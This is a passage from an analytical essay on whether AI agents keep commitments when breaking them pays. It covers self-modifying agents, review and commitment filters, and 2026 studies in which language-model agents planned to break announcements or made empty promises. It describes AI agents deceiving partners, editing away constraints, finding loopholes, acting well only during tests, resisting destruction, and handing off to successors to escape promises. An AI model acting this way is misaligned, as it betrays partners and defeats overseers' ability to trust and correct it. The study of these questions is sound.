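The suppliers can make the same calculation, so they stop trusting the agent in rounds 17 to 20. But then the agent has no trust to protect in those rounds, so it will also break its word in rounds 13 to 16. Suppliers who foresee this stop trusting it from round 13 on. After five steps of this reasoning, the suppliers don't trust the agent in any round. An agent that always kept its word would have ended with 20 × 30 − 100 = 500 after one hard case. The agent that re-evaluates gets nothing, although it never chooses an act that is worse by its own criterion.

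Real suppliers may not think five steps ahead. If they stop after one step, the agent loses only the last four rounds. But its good conduct then depends on suppliers not thinking further ahead, which is a poor basis for trust.

### What could hold the disposition in place?

As in Ainslie's lecture game, the trouble starts with the last round, so it helps if nobody knows which round that is. Suppose that after each round there is a chance *s* of another. The agent can expect *s*/(1 − *s*) more rounds, and keeping its word is worthwhile if 30*s*/(1 − *s*) is more than 100, so *s* must be above 0.77. If one later round in ten also brings a hard case, each round is worth only 20 on average, and *s* must be above 0.83. An agent in this position needs no special disposition, because keeping its word is its best act. It will break its word if it learns that the firm is about to replace it, or if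 keeping its word in a hard case loses it 1,000 and *s* is below 0.97.

Review can help if the suppliers see its results. Suppose the agent follows a rule of keeping its word and must submit any change in the rule to a reviewer. If the suppliers hear about a proposed change before they offer their terms, an agent that plans a breach in round 20 loses its terms for that round. The review has to finish before the change takes effect, because an agent that can accept the terms and then rewrite its rule within the round is as free to break its word as the driver at his door.

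The agent's criterion could also change. If it came to value a kept promise at 120 for its own sake, it would give up 100 to keep one even in round 20, but not 150. Finally, someone could make it impossible for the agent to break the promise, just as Ulysses' crew tied him to the mast so he couldn't go to the Sirens.

The table compares designs in round 20, when the agent has already received its terms and has nothing further to gain.

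| Design | What it does when keeping its word costs 100 | What could still lead to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best act at every step | Breaks its word | Nothing more is needed |
| Replaced its whole policy before round 1 | Keeps it | Some part of the old policy survives |
| Needs approval to change its rule | Keeps it if the reviewer refuses | The reviewer looks only at future results |
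| Filters its options through its commitments | Keeps it | Someone edits the filter |
| Values a kept promise at 120 | Keeps it | The cost rises above 120 |
| Has no means of breaking its word | Keeps it | The device fails |

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Steadfastness is worth 500 and constant re-evaluation is worth nothing, so an agent that can edit its own program has a reason to make itself steadfast. Whether it would stay steadfast depends on how it evaluates changes to itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action both does something in the world and chooses the policy that will select its next action. The agent may also change its utility function, which measures how good it takes an outcome to be.

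"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" illustrates the danger of self-modification with an agent rewarded for winning at chess. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. A "hedonistic" agent, which scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then, makes the change and no longer cares about chess. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions whatever it edits, so it is indifferent between harmless and harmful edits. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how its edited self would act. It leaves the bug alone because its edited self would win fewer games.

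Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. Hibbard reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a definite improvement. The later proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

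The agent's criterion stays fixed in these proofs, and a fixed criterion can lead the agent to drop a costly disposition. Designers often make learning systems explore by occasionally trying actions that don't look best. Everitt and colleagues point out that this usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may turn itself into one that doesn't explore. A habit of keeping promises at a loss also lowers expected utility in round 20, so the agent has the same reason to remove it.

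The proofs do not show whether the agent would make itself steadfast before round 1, because they assume that what it observes never depends on how it has modified itself. If suppliers inspect its policy and respond to what they find, that assumption fails, and a realistic agent could do best by choosing a policy under which it keeps its word in every round and always selects the same policy again. In round 20, the agent would not compare 100 with 0, because it would no longer have the policy that made such comparisons. Like the causal driver who rewrote himself, it would keep its word only to partners whose trust the rewriting could influence.

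Such an agent may no longer have its old criterion. Everitt and colleagues note that, for an agent that cannot modify itself, any policy maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action agrees with the policy. One could therefore describe the rewritten agent equally well as having a new policy or a new goal. A partial rewrite is less stable. If the agent adds a rule about keeping its word but retains a routine that deletes rules once they have no further benefit, the routine will delete the new rule too.

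### Who reviews the changes?

Some agents already edit themselves in simpler ways. *Layered Mutability* (2026) discusses agents that load a file describing themselves into every interaction. People's descriptions of themselves are only loosely connected to what they do, but editing this file may change an agent's behaviour at once. Such an agent might abandon a disposition by deleting a line of text.

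Putting the line back may not restore the disposition, because the agent keeps any memories it formed while the line was missing, and these may still affect what it does. *Layered Mutability* calls this a ratchet. A supplier who inspects the file once a week could find it intact even though the agent has changed, so a reviewer also has to check the agent's memory and any further training.

*Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that works under a written constitution and may rewrite its own code, prompts and identity profile. Several models review its changes, and the agent cannot delete or demote five core principles. Its operators can halt every process immediately, and the constitution rules out any argument for delay. The published principles concern the agent's character and its operators' control, but developers could protect a promise to an outsider in the same way.

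For that to work, the reviewers would need a different standard from the agent's. If they approve every change that improves future results, they will let the agent drop its promise in round 20, for the same reason it wants to. They should approve a change only on grounds that would justify reopening a resolution, such as evidence that a supplier had deceived the agent, and not because of a loss the agent foresaw.

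### Commitments as a filter

An agent can also take account of a commitment before it compares outcomes. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tests this in a simulated search and rescue. A user tells the agent to rescue one victim, John, but it may come across others on the way. Each victim has a deadline, and some areas are hazardous. The "utilitarian-deontic" agent diverts to another victim if this raises its utility score and the victim is not in a hazardous area. The "dutiful" agent also requires that it can still save John afterwards.

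Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran these agents and three others on 1,000 random maps, each with five victims. When crossing a hazard cost no extra time, the dutiful agent rescued its assigned victim in 81.1% of runs, and the utilitarian-deontic agent did so in 50.7%. The dutiful agent also saved more people on average, 1.54 compared with 1.36.

The dutiful agent probably saved more people, despite its extra restriction, because the utilitarian agent is short-sighted. The utilitarian agent compares its present situation only with the one it will be in when it has picked up the new victim. Having a victim on board adds 50 to its score, while a diversion that takes five units of time subtracts only 5, so it diverts. If John's deadline passes later in the journey, the comparison leaves out his death. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would have counted it. The dutiful agent also makes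 at most one extra rescue per mission, so the two designs differ in more than their treatment of commitments.

The experiment therefore shows that a commitment can correct for poor planning. People often make resolutions for the same reason. A harder test would be a diversion that saved two strangers but left John to die. A far-sighted utilitarian agent would divert, while the dutiful agent would refuse without weighing two lives against one, because its filter rejects any diversion that makes John's rescue impossible.

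A filter also needs a rule for when to release the agent from a commitment. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe the dutiful agent as preserving commitments while they remain feasible. But its test, applied literally after John was past saving, would block every other rescue, because no diversion would leave the agent able to save him. A good filter would release the agent once the commitment could no longer be met, but not because keeping it would have bad consequences. The filter also lasts only if the agent cannot remove it or does not want to, and the rescue agents could not consider whether theirs was still worth having.

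### An objective that favours commitments

Some objectives give an AI system a reason to bind itself from the start. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI system should try to increase people's power to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure a person's power by squaring the probability that she could reach each of her possible goals, adding up the squares, and taking the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

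Suppose a woman may want either tea or water, and a robot has two buttons. It secretly plans to bring tea if she presses the left one and water if she presses the right one. If the buttons have no labels, she has to guess, and she gets the drink she wants half the time. Her power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, she can be sure of getting the drink she wants, and her power rises to log₂(1 + 1) = 1. The robot can do only what it could do before, so the increase comes from her knowing what it will do.

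In the model, a commitment removes some of the robot's later options. If the robot commits to bringing tea when she presses the left button, it can no longer bring water when she does. The robot also assumes that she expects the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic, so they partly built the incentive into the model.

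Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives a similar result by assuming that the person is perfectly rational and thinks the robot might do anything it has not ruled out. It also assumes that the robot always picks the best action by its objective and that nobody's goals depend on whether it makes a commitment. Under these assumptions, the robot does at least as well, and usually better, by binding itself to the policy it would have followed anyway.

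This robot's problem is much easier than the driver's because it only has to announce its plans believably, while the driver has to commit himself to paying, which he would not otherwise do. Even if keeping a commitment later became disadvantageous, the model would not show whether the robot would choose to keep it, because the other actions would no longer be available.

Another of their examples comes closer to the driver's case. A person orders the robot to take one of two irreversible actions. A short delay would leave her in control for longer, because she could still change her mind. But if the robot always delayed, she could never get what she ordered, and her control would be worth nothing. In the formal version, the robot commits itself to obeying after she has confirmed the order a set number of times. If she makes mistakes 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value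 of her goal by 1%, it should ask for confirmation once. Further delay might again look attractive when she confirms, but the robot obeys because it has committed itself to doing so.

An objective that favours commitments may not favour honesty in general. Heitzig and Potham warn that the robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour if this helped them reach more of their goals. They also expect it to resist being destroyed in most cases, since it could then no longer help anyone. In all five training runs of their simulation, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door for a human and move out of the way. The simulation did not test whether the robot would keep a commitment when keeping it led to a worse result.

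### Dispositions that developers install

So far the agent has adopted its disposition because of what it would gain. Developers can also train a disposition into a system for its effects, without giving the system that reason for having it. In round 20, an agent that became steadfast to win trust can see that its reason no longer applies, while a system that simply objects to breaking its word never relied on that reason.

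The developers may also have a reason to want an agent to keep its word after the agent's own reason has run out. Suppose they run 1,000 copies of the purchasing agent, and suppliers judge all of them by the conduct of each. A copy in its last round saves 100 by breaking its word, but if the other 999 lose their terms for even one round, the developers lose 999 × 30 = 29,970. An agent that shared the developers' criterion would count this loss, but one concerned only with its own transactions would not, so the developers have a reason to give such an agent a motive to keep its word that doesn't depend on its own results.

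*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* recommends motives of this general kind. It argues that the most important motives for safely following instructions are those that make an AI reject options for rogue behaviour, and that these motives concern actions rather than long-term outcomes. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also sets a short list of hard constraints. Claude is meant to keep to them even when given a persuasive argument for an exception, and Anthropic accepts that this may occasionally lead Claude to act wrongly.

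Developers might instead try to install a useful false belief, as the hypnotist did for the driver. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) considers an AI that wants to maximize wellbeing and could replace humanity with beings who turn resources into happiness more efficiently. Its developers might train it to believe that humans are more valuable than any number of such beings. Barrington argues that the AI may find evidence that the belief is false and give it up, and that if its developers make the belief too firm to give up, the AI may draw further false conclusions. It might conclude, for instance, that human DNA is what makes humans valuable, and fill the world with unconscious creatures that have human DNA.

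Barrington prefers to give the AI a duty. The AI could then believe that the replacement would produce more value and still refuse to carry it out. In his model, the AI first compares how seriously each act is likely to violate its duties, and considers value only to break ties. Nearly every act carries some tiny risk of killing someone, so the model rounds expected violations. If it rounds to the nearest tenth of a killing, a one-in-a-million risk counts as zero, so the AI may drive to the shops. A 30% risk counts as 0.3, and no benefit can justify taking it when a safe alternative exists.

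Oddly, if small risks are rounded to zero, a person should sometimes do something he would refuse to do once he knew the facts, whatever they were. Barrington gives the example of a man aiming a revolver at a woman, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing will kill her, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, firing will only frighten her, and not firing will do no harm. The 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, so he should fire for the sake of the others who might die. But if he checked the chamber first, he would refuse whatever he found, because he would know that firing would either kill her or frighten her without helping anyone.

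Barrington replies that this is not irrational for someone who does not judge acts only by their outcomes. But it gives the man a reason not to check, since checking would stop him from firing. Anyone relying on such an agent would have to worry about what it had chosen not to find out, as well as whether it kept its duties.

Some researchers expect capable systems to drop duties like these because they think an agent that doesn't maximize expected value can be led into choices that leave it worse off by its own standard. Barrington answers that what a system learns depends on what its training rewards. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. His training method would punish the AI for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. A system trained this way would have no incentive to abandon the duty. This is a good reply if the training detects every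 serious violation. If it misses some, the system may learn to commit those.

### Will a capable optimizer find a way round?

An agent can keep a constraint in its program and still defeat the constraint's purpose. Suppose the purchasing agent has promised not to tell anyone a supplier's prices. It might publish the firm's total costs and quantities, from which a competitor could work out the prices. The supplier would then be no better off than if the agent had reconsidered its promise, even though it never did.

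Barrington concedes that an AI will have a motive to find loopholes in its duties, so developers must specify the duties precisely and instill them properly in training. In one of his designs, a maximizer proposes acts and a vetoer rejects those that carry an unacceptable risk of violating a duty. He expects the maximizer to learn that forbidden acts are worthless because the vetoer will block them. But the maximizer learns only which acts the vetoer blocks, and these may not include every forbidden act.

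This weakness gets worse as the maximizer searches more plans. Suppose the vetoer wrongly approves one forbidden plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. If the maximizer tries ten forbidden plans, the chance that at least one is approved is about 1%. If it tries 10,000, the chance is more than 99.99%. The same duty and vetoer may therefore be adequate for a weak planner but useless against a strong one.

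In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes suggests that such a constraint could be something an AI cares about and applies its intelligence to. He objects to the way people often picture constraints, as rules that an AI follows grudgingly while it looks for loopholes. An agent that cared about keeping the supplier's confidence would notice that publishing the totals revealed the prices and would count this against the plan, and greater intelligence would help it close such loopholes.

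A reply in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 2* argues that even an agent enthusiastic about a constraint implicitly searches for loopholes if it also has other goals. It looks for a plan that satisfies the constraint and those goals together, and the plan that best serves the goals while seeming to respect the constraint may be one where the agent misunderstands the constraint. For example, an agent that cares about confidentiality may still misjudge what confidentiality requires in an unusual case.

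The disagreement depends partly on where the constraint enters the agent's thinking. If the agent looks for the most profitable plan and only then checks it, the calculation about the vetoer applies. But the agent's concern for the supplier may also affect which plans it considers, just as an honest accountant doesn't usually list possible frauds and check each one for legality. In that case it may consider ten forbidden plans instead of 10,000, and the same error rate does much less harm.

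Continued training could turn an agent that cares about its constraint into one that evades it. If developers reward a system for its profits and fail to notice a loophole, each successful use of the loophole makes the system more likely to use it again. Optimists answer that developers can test for the motives they want and try again when the tests go badly. This is reasonable unless the system is deliberately behaving well during the tests, the case in which developers most need to know its motives.

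The reply to *Foom & Doom 2* also argues that an AI needs extra machinery to pass on to a successor any preferences that are not about consequences, and that building a successor is much like modifying oneself. An agent that wants high profits has a reason to build a successor that also wants them, because that will lead to more profits. But an agent that merely objects to breaking its own promises does not obviously have a reason to make its successor object to breaking promises.

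One answer is that an agent's future self is also a kind of successor. If an agent endorses its norm on reflection and wouldn't remove it from itself, it would be strange for the agent to leave the norm out of a system that takes over its work. This is plausible if the agent cares whether its promises are kept, whoever has to keep them, but less plausible if it cares only about what it does itself. The purchasing agent could then keep its word through all 20 rounds and, before a costly promise fell due, hand the account to a new agent that had never promised anything.

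## Do today's language-model agents keep their word when breaking it pays?

Language-model agents are programs in which a model such as GPT or Claude decides what to say and do. In experiments, they often say they will do one thing and then do another. This alone doesn't show that they abandon commitments when keeping them becomes disadvantageous, because an agent can fail to keep a promise for several reasons. Suppose an agent tells a supplier on Monday that it will pay him on Friday, and then doesn't pay.

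| Failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The promise was never meant | On Monday the agent already planned to keep the money |
| The promise was impossible to keep | The agent had no way of making a payment |
| The agent lost the promise | By Friday its memory no longer contained the promise |
| The agent reopened the promise | It meant to pay, remembered on Friday, compared paying with not paying, and kept the money |

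Only cases where an agent reconsiders its promise directly test whether it keeps a useful disposition when acting on it looks worse. The failures also need different remedies. A payment tool would fix the problem if the agent had no means to pay, and a written record would fix it if the agent forgot its promise, but neither would help if the agent never meant to pay.

### Announcements that researchers assigned

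In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models in six games. A prompt told the model the rules, which action it had publicly announced, and what the other players had announced. The model then chose its real action in private. It played each game only once and faced no penalty for departing from its announcement. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

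But Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models so that every model would face the same situations. The prompts also told each model that its goal was to maximize its payout. The models had made no plan or decision before reading the prompt, so a model that deviated was not hiding a plan or going back on a decision.

This method also affects the rate itself. In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. In a group of five, a player gets back only 0.3 of each token he contributes, so he always earns most by contributing nothing. A model that always contributed nothing would match its announcement only when the researchers had assigned it zero, which happens in one case in six. It would therefore deviate in 83% of cases, which is GPT-5's rate. In the Diner's Dilemma, friends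 split a restaurant bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish. A model that always ordered it would deviate half the time, and GPT-5's rate was 50%. Both figures are consistent with the announcement having no influence on GPT-5. Qwen3-30B kept to every contribution the researchers assigned it, at least when judged by the most common of its five answers.

Some announcements were also pointless to keep. In the Weakest Link game, a player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own effort. If someone else makes no effort, a player who keeps an announcement of 5 loses 10 and helps nobody. Models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. The overall rate of 56.6% combines these cases.

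Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, score the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations for signs of awareness. For most of the models, the reasoning behind most deviations showed little or no acknowledgement that the choice contradicted the announcement. The researchers conclude that the usual failure looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoffs than deliberate deception. The evidence for this is limited because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model could have considered the announcement without mentioning it. It also had little reason to discuss breaking a promise, since it had not made one.

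### Announcements that agents made themselves

In *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let agents choose their own announcements. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in the same six games, now with five players and ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw everyone's announcements, and then chose its action. Afterwards it saw the others' actions and rated how much it trusted each player.

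When all five players used the same model, how often they broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude never did so in the Weakest Link game, but did in 61.9% of its decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across games, and Llama's from about 10% to 98.6%. The table shows some of these results as percentages of all decisions.

| Model and game | Breach already in the private plan | Breach not in the plan |
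|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 96.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama, El Farol Bar | 98.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude, Weakest Link | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude, Volunteer's Dilemma | 27.5 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 1.3 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2, El Farol Bar | 15.9 | 33.4 |

Across all 18 combinations of model and game, agents had already planned about 79% of their breaches. An agent that plans to contradict its own announcement never meant it, so most of these breaches are not cases of reopening.

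They may still have the same cause. An agent that foresees its own breach as clearly as the stranded driver did, but can hide its plan, can promise while intending to break its word. A capable agent that judges every act by its outcome might therefore make many insincere promises and rarely reconsider a sincere one. The plans are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

A written plan may not show how the model reached its choice. The model generates the plan as text, which is why Shi and colleagues describe their measure as self-reported. They also asked the agent separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. They showed the agent its plan again before the final choice, so some agents may have broken their announcements partly because they were following the plan.

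### Breaches that were not in the plan

Shi and colleagues single out GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma as an exception. In this game, volunteers earn 0, while everyone else earns 1 if at least one player volunteers and loses 5 if nobody does. Unplanned breaches made up 27.9% of GPT-5.2's decisions and planned ones 1.3%. Its breach rate rose from 10% in the first round to between 31% and 38% from the fourth round on. Unplanned breaches also outnumbered planned ones for Claude in the same game and for GPT-5.2 in the El Farol Bar, where going out pays only if fewer than half the group go.

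These look more like reopened commitments, but there are two other explanations. Agents saw all the announcements only after making their own, so an agent that had announced it would volunteer and then learned that three others had done the same could reasonably expect not to be needed. The agent may also have planned for this. The planning prompt asked how it would react to the others' announcements, but the researchers classified it by comparing only its main intended action with what it said and did. An agent whose plan was "volunteer, unless others offer to" would count as breaking its word without having planned to.

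GPT-5.2's flexibility did not serve the group well. Its agents averaged −0.73 per round, but would have earned 0 if all five had always volunteered. Each agent may have held back because it expected another to do as it had announced, and sometimes none did.

### When breaking an announcement helps others

A high breach rate does not always mean that agents exploit each other. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish gives the person who orders it 10 units of enjoyment and adds 8 to the shared bill, while the cheap one gives 5 and adds 2. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each gets 5 − 2 = 3. If they all order the expensive one, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. GPT-5.2's agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, earning 2.00. Llama's agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99.

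Both models broke their announcements more than 96% of the time. But the Llama agents broke theirs by cooperating: they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. When everyone else ordered the cheap dish, a Llama agent would have earned 3.8 more by keeping its word, since it would have gained 5 in enjoyment and paid only 1.2 more.

A low breach rate can be just as misleading. Claude had a perfect record in the Weakest Link game, but its agents all announced and chose the maximum effort. Maximum effort is the most profitable choice when everyone else makes it, so no agent could have gained by breaking its word. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's breach rate fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second because its agents mostly stopped announcing the cheap dish. They kept ordering the expensive one, and their average payoff stayed at about 2.

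Claude's results in the public goods game are better evidence that agents can keep their word when doing so lowers their payoff. In the last round, its agents broke only 8% of their announcements and earned an average of 6.07. Five players who contribute an average of *c* tokens earn an average of 5 + 0.5*c*, so these agents were contributing about 2.1 tokens each. Every token reduced the contributor's own payoff in that round by 0.7, so many agents must have kept announcements that left them worse off in the short run. They may have done so to protect their reputation, because the others rated their reliability after every round and the published prompts did not tell them which round would be the last. An outcome-focused agent would have reason to keep its word under those conditions.

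In mixed groups, an agent's readiness to trust others may raise or lower its earnings, depending on the group. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat them as talk. This explanation does not fit every group. Two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 more than their partners, although a single Llama agent among four had earned less.

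### Contracts and messages

The games so far used bare rules and payoffs. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,535 scenarios with more realistic stakes, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. Two copies of a model chose separately, one for each side. Across 15 models, the pairs reached the outcome with the highest total welfare in 61% of cases.

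Cobben and colleagues then tested six models with extra text describing arrangements that might help. In one, the two sides exchanged non-binding messages, and in another they made a binding contract. Contracts raised the share of welfare-maximizing outcomes by 3 percentage points from 62%, the smallest gain of the five arrangements. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised it by 31 points.

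In Chicken, promises made matters worse. Each side can swerve or go straight. Going straight is best if the other side swerves, but if both go straight they crash, which is the worst result for both. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Cobben and colleagues explain that models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve. If both sides promise to swerve and both reason this way, they break their promises and crash.

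The contracts existed only in the prompt, and nothing stopped a model from choosing the forbidden action, so they were not real commitment devices. The Chicken result is therefore better evidence of how models respond to a description of someone else's commitment than of whether they keep their own.

Models may keep their word more often when the situation looks less like a game. In the same benchmark, both copies cooperated in 47% of Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios told as stories. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, both copies defected in about 91% of cases. The experiments on announcements also showed models explicit rules and payoffs and told them to maximize their own results, so the breach rates in those experiments may not apply to ordinary work.

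### Promises that agents could not keep

A chatbot that offers to remind someone tomorrow may be unable to, because it runs only when the user writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 293 requests for reminders, later deliveries and similar services. Four small open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, given no tools and no description of how they ran, failed in 45.9% of their replies, promising something impossible in 37.2% and falsely claiming to have done something in another 8.7%.

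The exact rate is uncertain because an automatic checker labelled the replies, and people who reviewed a sample thought it flagged too many. Even after correcting for this, Tang and colleagues put the rate at 31.5% or more. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies, though it judged them itself. It was not included in either experiment on broken announcements, so we can't infer from its low rate of empty promises whether it would keep a promise when it could gain by breaking it.

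Telling the small models that they could not act after the conversation reduced their failures from 45.9% to 25.0%. Giving them a scheduling tool reduced failures to 14.8%. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, the models failed to call the tool for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. They could have kept these promises by calling it. No one had tempted the models to break their word, and they gained nothing by doing so.

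### Plans kept outside the model

An agent that works for hundreds of steps may lose track of what it set out to do. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) built an agent for the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in which ordinary program code stored the current plan and helped carry it out. When Arjmandi removed this store, the measured rate at which the agent abandoned its plan rose from 0 to 100%.

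This comparison used one game and three runs in each condition, and the abandonment rate could be calculated in only two of the three runs without the store. No agent in any of the project's 52 runs completed a level. More fundamentally, the agent without the store had no plan that it could abandon. Arjmandi's software worked out the plan the complete system would have followed, kept it hidden from the agent, and scored the agent against it.

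The result suggests that an external plan can keep an agent on course while code enforces the plan. It does not show that a model forgot a commitment it had made. To test for such forgetting, a researcher would have to let the agent adopt a plan, confirm that it could state the plan, and then remove the record.

### An experiment that would isolate reopening

Researchers can save a conversation just after a language-model agent has made a promise, then continue from that point in several different ways, which they cannot do with people.

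Suppose an agent asks a supplier for early delivery and offers, in its own words, to pay 100 extra afterwards. It knows the cost, has a working payment tool, and could have declined the deal. The supplier delivers. The agent then learns, as it had expected from the start, that they will do no more business and that nobody else will hear whether it paid. The researchers copy the conversation at this point and remind every copy of the promise. They continue the copies as follows:

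- **Ordinary:** they ask the agent to finish the order.
- **Reconsidering:** they ask it to compare the results of paying and not paying, and then finish the order.
- **Unrelated thinking:** they ask it to check the delivery list at similar length, and then finish the order.
- **New information:** they tell it that the supplier lied about the delivery, and then ask it to finish the order.

All the copies share the same promise, so insincere promises are equally common in each group. The reminder rules out forgetting, and the payment tool rules out being unable to pay. If agents paid in 900 of 1,000 copies after unrelated thinking but in only 600 of 1,000 after reconsidering, the request to reconsider would have lowered the payment rate by 30 percentage points. The group with new information would show whether agents can tell a good reason to reconsider from a cost they foresaw. An agent that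 paid even a supplier who had deceived it might be stubborn, which would make its high payment rate in the other groups less impressive.

The result would depend on the instructions as much as on the promise. If researchers told the agent to maximize its own payout, as in the experiments on announcements, a broken promise might show only that the agent had followed instructions. They could run the test once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to get the best overall results for the firm. Varying the payment from 1 to 900 would show whether the agent's reliability declines gradually or disappears at a particular amount.

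Asking a model about Newcomb's problem or the stranded driver would not replace this test, because a model can repeat an argument for paying that it learned from philosophical texts and still keep the money when payment is due. Its answers would be more useful if researchers compared them with what the same model did after making its own promise.

In this design, asking an agent to compare paying with not paying may hint that it should not pay. An agent that always reconsiders without prompting would also break its promise equally often in the first three groups, so it would look like an agent that never meant to pay. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving the agent a private chance to schedule the payment as soon as it promises. If it declines, it may never have intended to pay. If it schedules the payment and cancels it after the delivery, having learned nothing new, it probably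 reconsidered. Some agents might schedule the payment only because they know they can cancel it, so the researchers should also tell a randomly chosen group that the schedule is final. If agents in that group are much less willing to schedule the payment, many of the others were probably relying on being able to cancel.
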